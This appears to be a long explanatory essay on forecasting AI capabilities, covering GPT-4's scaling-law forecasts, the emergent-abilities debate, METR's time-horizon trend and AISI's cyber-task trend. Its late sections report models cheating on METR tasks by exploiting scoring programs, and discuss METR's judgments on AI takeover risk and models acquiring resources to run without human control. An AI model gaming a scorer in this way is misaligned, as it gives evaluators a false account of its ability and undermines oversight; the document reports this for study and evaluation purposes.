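Engineers who replace a shutdown system usually have only one old version to learn from. But an AI developer can first train a series of small models, measure how performance changes with scale, and use the trend to predict how a large model will perform. The best-known example is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI released with the language model GPT-4.

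A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted methods that would behave predictably from small runs to large ones. The company used small runs to forecast GPT-4's final loss and how often the model would write working programs. OpenAI described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

### Predicting the loss

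A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if p were always 50% and 0.22 if p were always 80%.

OpenAI used a scaling law of the form

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c,

where C is the amount of training computation and a, b and c are positive constants estimated from small runs. (OpenAI writes the exponent as b, so its b is negative.) The first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computation the developer uses, because nobody can always know which word a writer will choose next.

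Suppose three small runs give these invented results.

| Training computation | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 1.00 and the second by 0.50. According to the formula, each further hundredfold increase should lower it by half as much as the one before, so by 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. These further reductions add up to 0.50, so c is 1.50 − 0.50 = 1.00. That makes a 2.00 and b about 0.15. A run with 10,000 times more computation than the largest of the three should have a loss of 1.50 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 1.125.

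A forecaster who left out c and fitted a plain power law to the last two runs would predict a loss of 0.84, which is below the irreducible loss. Small measurement errors also become larger errors in the forecast. If the third run's loss were 1.52 instead of 1.50, the forecast would rise from 1.125 to about 1.18. Three runs can't test the formula, because its three constants can be chosen to fit them exactly. A fourth run with a computation of one million, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.25, would test it.

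OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from it. OpenAI says the forecast was highly accurate and published a graph of the fit, but not the curve's constants or the size of the error.

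### Predicting how often programs would work

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss for its own sake, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks models to write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, approximately,

−(mean of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants and the mean is over a set of problems.

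Suppose the mean log pass rate is −4.0 for one small model and −2.8 for another trained with ten times the computation. These correspond to typical pass rates of 1.8% and 6.1%. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the mean log pass rate by 0.7, so after three more increases it should be −2.8 × 0.7³ = −0.96, a typical pass rate of 38%.

The method does not work when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It made its forecasts from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation and registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended.

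OpenAI published a graph for the third-easiest group and called that forecast very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI again gave no figures for the forecast errors. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval overall, compared with 48% for its predecessor GPT-3.5, but OpenAI published forecasts for groups of problems, not for the overall score.

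OpenAI conjectured that the same relation holds for every problem in the benchmark, but it could test this only on problems that small models already solved occasionally. Often, no small model has ever completed the dangerous tasks that evaluators most want to forecast. In the earlier example, where all twelve models failed, OpenAI's method would have had no successes from which to fit the relation.

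### A downward trend that reversed

OpenAI also reported a task on which extending the earlier trend would have given a wrong prediction. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 99 entries and the 11 that won prizes.

In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winners, the model must judge whether somebody was right to accept a bet. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet lost. The final question breaks this pattern. In one version, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. He still made a bad decision, because the bet loses $46.70 on average.

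The smallest models did about as well as random guessing. Models began to do worse than chance at roughly 10²² arithmetic operations of training. GPT-4 did well, although anyone extending this decline would have expected it to do badly.

The task may contain an easier one, judging a bet by its outcome. On this explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones learn the easier one and answer wrongly, and large ones work out the odds. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed this as a speculative hypothesis in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* and did not test it directly. They ran all eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. Performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and simply rose on one.

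OpenAI noted the similarity to its own result. A forecaster who knew about PaLM would have had some reason to expect GPT-4 to reverse the trend. McKenzie and colleagues also report some signs of a reversal on Hindsight Neglect in a series of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further on answers people rated highly. The direction of a trend can also depend on how a model is prompted. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks still showed a steady decline. Trends can also reverse in the other direction. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, McKenzie and colleagues found that models improved with scale and then got worse.

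### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

A score can jump even when loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99, its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 36% to 82%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model with 0.90 accuracy per step that corrected half its errors would succeed 36% of the time instead of 12%.

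In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps in ability. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they argue that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply.

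Another of their cases is a reason for caution about claims that a model cannot do something. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be responsible and recommended trying a different one. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training computation. GPT-3's developers reported the failure correctly but seem to have been wrong about what would fix it.

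*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score had produced many of the jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question.

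Their mathematical model is like the 20-step task. If a language model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a five-token answer right with probability about p⁵. At p = 0.3 that is 0.24%, so on 100 questions the model will most likely score zero. On 10,000 questions it should get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model did better than chance, including those that had appeared unable to do the task. When they counted how many tokens in an answer needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with scale. They also produced apparent jumps in the performance of image models by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

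Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. They also doubted that a lack of partial credit could fully explain the jumps, since some occurred on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold.

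*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.3 and the most probable wrong option 0.2 answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 0.4 and 0.45, its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

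Some sudden jumps in performance remain even under smooth scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training and found that it began to improve only once loss had dropped below a threshold. The same pattern appeared under two scores that give credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into separate groups on an addition task, even under a continuous measure of error. A forecaster who trained one small model of that kind might not be able to predict how a second would perform.

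Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their paper does not claim that emergent abilities are impossible. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases and that others are real. It adds that researchers still can't tell which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

Smooth growth in an ability helps with forecasting, because there was something to measure before the score moved, but it is less reassuring about the danger. If the 20 steps make up a computer break-in, a model that succeeds 82% of the time is much more dangerous than one that succeeds 12% of the time, even if the improvement at each step was gradual.

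### How often task scores follow a curve

OpenAI's success with HumanEval might have been typical or lucky. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose team had trained models at many scales. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or had no visible trend.

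The 39% describes the tasks in one study, not the chance that any given forecast will succeed. The tasks were not a random sample of everything a model might do, and a different curve might have fitted some of the 28. But the tasks were well-known benchmarks, so the irregular ones are hard to dismiss as oddities.

Lourie and colleagues also found that ordinary choices by researchers could change a trend. Researchers compare models trained on two different collections of text by measuring each model's loss on a third. On one question-answering task, which collection appeared better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. Two studies shared ten tasks, and the trends on three of them clearly differed between the studies. On one of the three, a set of yes-or-no questions, the results of one study seemed to have no trend because its models covered too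 narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in the other study, which covered a wider range.

Some forecasters now first predict a model's loss on the task itself, then convert that loss into a score. This way they don't have to assume that loss on general text is a good guide to every task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this method works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and that loss on a task may still be a poor guide to the performance people care about.

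*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts scores with a neural network instead of one formula for all tasks. The network was trained on scores from publicly available models, saved at several points in training, to learn how scores tend to develop. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked for model families that were not in its training data.

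An average error of about two points is impressive, but it could still include a very large error on one task. For example, the average would be about two if the error were one point on 65 tasks and 66 points on the last. The method also uses a model's scores from earlier in training, while OpenAI's loss forecast used no partial results from GPT-4, so the two prediction problems are not quite the same.

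### Learning from other developers' models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models, but they can test models that others have released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families. Three underlying scores explained about 97% of the variation in these results. The first, a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80%, and the other two roughly reflected reasoning and programming.

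Their forecasts use two relations. For a model whose scores on the three scales are S,

expected accuracy = σ(β·S + α), and S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the earlier formula for ability. The constants β and α belong to the task and are the same for all families, whereas θ and ν describe how efficiently a particular family turns computation into ability. One developer may need ten times as much computation as another to reach the same S, but both models should then do about equally well on the task.

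This also explains how a steady improvement can look like a jump. If β·S + α rises from −3 to −1 to 1 to 3 across four models, expected accuracy goes from 5% to 27% to 73% to 95%. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see accuracy jump from 5% to 95%.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that others had called emergent, their forecasts were much more accurate than those based on training computation alone. In May 2024 they publicly registered their formulas, and four months later they checked them against 20 newer models, including Meta's much larger Llama 3.1-405B, and found that the forecasts remained accurate. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two benchmarks for agents, though they tested these predictions on only the top tenth of models on each benchmark.

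Their method can use models trained with different recipes, but it needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. An evaluator could use it to estimate a dangerous ability from harmless tests of an existing model. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the evaluator must also predict S from the planned computation, which adds error. S could also become a poor predictor of performance on a task if a developer trained a model specifically for that task. The programming scale partly protects against this, since the sample included models trained mainly on code.

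### What warranted the GPT-4 forecast

The loss forecast was credible because OpenAI had trained the small models by the same methods as GPT-4, and loss was already known to behave regularly under such conditions. Wei, Tay and colleagues note that researchers had found smooth curves for loss over more than seven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI was extrapolating over four. The fit of the curve couldn't have justified the forecast by itself, because many curves fit a few small runs. On Hindsight Neglect, for example, a falling line would have fitted the earlier models well enough.

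These are the kind of domain facts that Norton's material theory requires. OpenAI's engineers helped make them true by designing training methods to behave the same way at different scales.

However, a shared training procedure is not enough to predict a task score. Google used one procedure to train its PaLM models, but their scores on six inverse-scaling tasks fell and then rose with scale. The HumanEval forecast also depended on pass rates for the chosen problems changing steadily with scale, and OpenAI had evidence of this only for problems that small models sometimes solved.

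GPT-4's reversal on Hindsight Neglect is less clear evidence about scale. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with several older models, including some from its commercial service, and these may have had a different recipe. McKenzie and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the GPT-4 model in that test had received reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that uses people's ratings of answers. Scale, a new recipe or the later training could each have contributed to the reversal.

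A developer can check some of these conditions before starting a large run, including whether small models ever succeed at the task and whether their losses cover a wide enough range to reveal a trend. It can also run a backtest by fitting a curve to the smallest models and using it to predict the medium-sized ones. But a curve could pass that backtest on Hindsight Neglect and still miss a reversal at a larger scale. Knowing why the trend exists would help more. If models get the wrong answer because they are doing an easier task instead, a forecaster should expect the trend to reverse once they can do the harder one.

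Outsiders could check very little of this for GPT-4. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons to withhold the model's size, its training computation, how the dataset was built and the training method. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI's statement that the runs used the same recipe, and OpenAI published the forecasts only with the results.

### Gains from later training and from computation during use

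The GPT-4 forecasts concerned pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. At the time, pre-training largely determined GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more, including to teach models to work through problems in many steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "reasoning models" that combine reinforcement learning with a search for answers during use. A scaling law for pre-training doesn't account for the reinforcement learning or the search, so two models with the same pre-training loss could receive the same forecast but perform very differently.

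*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with similar amounts of computation perform very differently because later training brings out abilities they already had. It also cites evidence that training models on tasks like those in a benchmark can make scores look more predictable, which complicates comparisons between older and newer models. If a trend fits the scores well after such training, the fit may partly reflect how developers prepared the models for the test.

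Some gains from letting a model compute more when it answers are predictable. Ruan and colleagues used results from weaker models to forecast how much stronger models would gain on school mathematics problems from writing out their reasoning, and from doing so five times and taking the most common answer. The benefit of written reasoning grew much faster with ability than the added benefit of combining five answers. But they applied the same techniques to every model, whereas developers choose their own tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning.

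To extend OpenAI's method, a developer would need small runs that also shared the large model's recipe for this later training. The developer would have to measure how scores change with the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning, rather than assume that the exponent from pre-training still applied. The forecast would also have to specify how much computation people may use when they run the model, because repeated attempts make success more likely. If a model completes a task only once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts and tell when one has worked has a 63% chance of success.

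## Forecasting how long a task later AI agents can complete

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because it controlled every training run used in the forecast. Outsiders rarely know how much computation a developer used, but they know when a model came out and can test it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, plots one measure of ability against release date. Many claims about what the next models will be able to do are based on this chart.

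### Reading a time horizon off a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, it does not measure how long the model can work unattended.

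METR pays software engineers to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, typically out of about four attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used in early 2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those. Models attempt the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results.

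For each model METR then fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. When p is 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

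OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.4, or 2.43 doublings, so β is about 0.57 and α about 4.2. On this curve, the model succeeds at 95% of five-minute tasks, 29% of eight-hour tasks and 19% of sixteen-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore not a limit on the length of task the model can complete, since it fails some tasks that take a human five minutes and completes some that take two working days.

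The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, refitted METR's data for 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their version also predicted results on withheld tasks better. They do not dispute the exponential growth, because METR fits the curves without using release dates.

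Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon among current models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

### What METR said about the models after GPT-5

In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that further "incremental development" was very unlikely to lead to either of two dangers: future AI that made AI researchers more than ten times faster, or future AI that could acquire and keep the resources to run without human control. METR restated the claim in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and defined "incremental" as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's architecture or in what it could access.

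That claim has no date. If the next model improved by more than the stated amount, the claim would no longer apply, rather than being false. METR acknowledged the circularity and said it would define later claims by inputs such as calendar time or computation.

For the November report, METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving and how long GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was, then projected the growth forward. It started the projection 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally. METR took the 97.5th percentile of these forecasts, which was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

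The horizon would have had to double about every three months, counting the extra 60 days, to rise from 2 hours 42 minutes to that bound. METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time was seven months, so the bound left a considerable margin.

To link time horizons to danger, METR argued that a model with a time horizon below 20 hours would fail at least half the time on projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game, and that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. It concluded that, if the trend held, the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low. METR said it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation, either of which could break the trend.

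OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours, according to Aigazine. That is less than half of METR's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, which covered only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the same month, and in March METR measured "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports. A regulator who applied the bound to all developers would probably have been wrong within five months.

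### How much the choice of trend matters

In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements that included more long tasks. The horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon in that version, 214 minutes, and projects it to the release dates of two later models, 182 and 392 days after GPT-5's release.

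| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (about seven months) | 6.6 hours | 13 hours |
| 131 days | 9.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 89 days | 14.7 hours | 76 hours |
| What METR measured | Just under 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | About a human work week (GPT-6 Astra) |

Only the seven-month rate of these three was public when GPT-5 came out, and its forecast for February was too low by almost half. METR's original paper had also mentioned that the pace since 2024 was faster, with one doubling every three to five months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that this was based on six models. A forecaster who had trusted that faster pace and chosen a doubling time of four months would have predicted about 10 hours.

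The starting point changed too. In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes, not 214. From there, the seven-month trend gives only 4.2 hours by February. Part of the gap between that forecast and 12 hours comes from the new set of tasks, not from faster progress.

METR then corrected its analysis in March 2026, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The 214-minute figure is from before the correction and the 12-hour figure is from after it, so they are not strictly comparable. If the correction lowered GPT-5's value by the full 20%, the three February forecasts would be 5.2, 7.5 and 11.8 hours, and the fastest trend's forecast would almost exactly match the 12-hour figure.

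Even without these complications, the measurement of Opus 4.6 could not have shown which trend was right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, which contains all three forecasts. METR says that errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated because they come largely from the choice of tasks, so a comparison of two models is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. This correlation helps less when one of the models has solved some of the hardest tasks.

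Several results in a row are better evidence than a single one. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had all reached the seven-month curve's values one to three months early. So by November 2025 there was already some reason to expect that the seven-month trend would be too slow.

The September figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, growth from GPT-5's 214 minutes implies one doubling every 112 days, or 3.7 months. The agreement is encouraging but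 rough, because METR changed the tasks again and added much longer ones.

### A method checked on past models first

METR's forecasts extrapolate a single measure. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six forecasting methods and backtested them before using one.

Two of the methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training computation. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from the date or the computation, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The general measure is either the main component of a model's scores across many benchmarks, much like the general-ability score of Ruan and colleagues, or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two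 models' answers.

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues ordered 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square), in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Measure used in between | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
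|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main component of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Although the route through release date and Elo came second, they chose it because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores. They then forecast results for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests fixing real bugs in software projects, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, on a scale where a human expert scores 1.

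| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

The two columns differ because elicitation greatly affected scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best one on the public leaderboard.

The backtest gives these forecasts limited support. It used six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, none of which tests agents. Some of its test periods were only two months long, while the forecasts were for eleven months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues therefore had to assume that a method that worked on these benchmarks over short periods would also work on agent benchmarks over longer ones. They acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer periods.

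The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly accurate. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 as the benchmark's milestone for November 2025, and Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for it. That is about 6 points below the 87% forecast, which is smaller than the typical backtest error. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies to models run on the forecasters' own scaffold, which stops after 50 messages. The 66% forecast for Cybench is also hard to check, because developers' scores often come from a subset of the tasks or allow several attempts. The RE-Bench forecast is almost impossible to refute because its 95% interval for when models would match the expert ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

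Later evidence makes the 6-point error difficult to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore score only about 84%, unless its solutions happened to match what the faulty tests required. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%, and on these figures their forecast of 87% was higher than a model could reliably score by solving the problems correctly.

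OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, while the faulty tests would lower them. Nobody knows how much each affected the 81%. So although the forecast was close to the published score, that is weak evidence that the method correctly predicted how well models would fix software.

### When the tasks run out

Measuring a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of the second kind. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, and METR treats measurements above that length as unreliable.

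With so few long tasks, one result can change the estimate a lot. Suppose an evaluator placed the curve using only five tasks of equal length, with β at 0.57 as before. If the model completed three of them instead of two, its estimated horizon would be 2.7 times as long. METR uses all its tasks, so the real effect is smaller, but the long ones matter most for a strong model. David Rein of METR wrote about the results for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

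This limit also affected the November 2025 forecast. To estimate the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR had calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR thought were faulty. The 13-hour bound was therefore close to that maximum, and the suite could not have shown clearly whether a model had passed 20 hours.

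Leaving out the unreliable measurements can also make growth look slower than it is, because it removes the highest values and keeps lower ones from the same period. *The Customer Is the Builder* does this when it follows METR's rule and fits its trend without models measured above 16 hours. The paper also notes that its error bands reflect differences between models but not the choice of tasks.

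Models add more uncertainty when they cheat, getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs, about 4%, and counted those runs as failures, which lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. If METR had counted the cheating as success and also dropped the seven faulty tasks, the estimate would have been 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours.

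Either way of scoring is defensible, because cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored cheating, and it called the figures not robust. A forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon could have been right under one rule and wrong under another, so a forecaster has to state the scoring rule in advance along with the number.

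METR's November 2026 update adds longer tasks, which should raise the ceiling. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same relation between human time and difficulty as shorter ones do. The curve might flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, which would make models appear to leap ahead, or it might steepen, which would make progress appear to stall.

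### What a trend without a mechanism can warrant

Pimpale and colleagues say there is no inherent reason for release date to affect performance, and use it as a stand-in for better algorithms and more computation. On Norton's view, we would need a fact about those causes to justify extending the trend, for example that developers will keep increasing computation at the same rate and that it will keep having the same effect. METR's chart is evidence that some such fact held in the past, but it can't show how long it will continue to hold.

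*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a possible mechanism for part of the pattern. An agent may have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human, so that its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a half-life of 162 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. METR measured about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80, which is consistent with the prediction. But a constant chance of failure also implies a success rate below 2% on a sixteen-hour task, where METR's curve gives 19%. An evaluator worried about rare successes at long tasks would need to know which estimate is right.

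Even if the half-life is real, it explains only why a given model does worse on longer tasks, not why the half-life should double every few months, which is the trend forecasters project.

There are signs that the causes are changing. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. But in November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR ruled out extra computation as the reason and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

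Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If this is right, a trend fitted to models from before late 2025 describes a process one leading developer no longer follows. Yet the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is within the range of three to four months that METR had already found for recent models. Either the change at Anthropic has not yet affected released models, or METR's chart is too noisy to show it.

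How far ahead a forecast is useful depends on how quickly the plausible trends diverge. After three months, a forecast that assumes the horizon doubles every 89 days is 1.5 times as high as one that assumes it doubles every 207 days. After six months it is 2.2 times as high, after a year 5 times, and after two years 26 times. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, gives an example. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra apparently reached about twice that in September.

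So METR had reasonable grounds for a six-month forecast with a wide margin, but the same line would give little support to a claim about 2028. By November 2025 METR had been making such projections for only about eight months, and it said the trend might turn out less informative than it hoped. It also asked OpenAI for information about the assumptions behind its 20-hour limit, which OpenAI supplied in confidence and METR did not independently verify. Knowledge of a developer's plans is the sort of evidence that could tell a forecaster whether the causes of the trend are about to change. (The UK AI Security Institute has also published a trend for cyber tasks, which raises some of the same questions.)

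If the trend supports forecasts at all, it supports them only for tasks like those METR used. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a program can score all of these tasks, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. METR's own *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that when an agent attempted a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a human's review.

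METR's November 2026 update included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

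This gap is reassuring for METR's claim that OpenAI's next models would be safe, because METR used the benchmark as a rough upper limit on what models could do in practice. But that use depends on real-world ability continuing to lag behind benchmark results, a second regularity that METR took from experience with earlier models. A developer could narrow the gap by starting to train its models on long, messy projects, without changing how fast the time horizon grows.

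## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber trend

METR's chart covers software work in general. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government established in 2023 to test leading models, tracks a similar measure for hacking alone. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time almost in half, and by May two new models had performed better than even the shorter doubling time predicted.

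### The measure

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes a "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, much as METR does, but at 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

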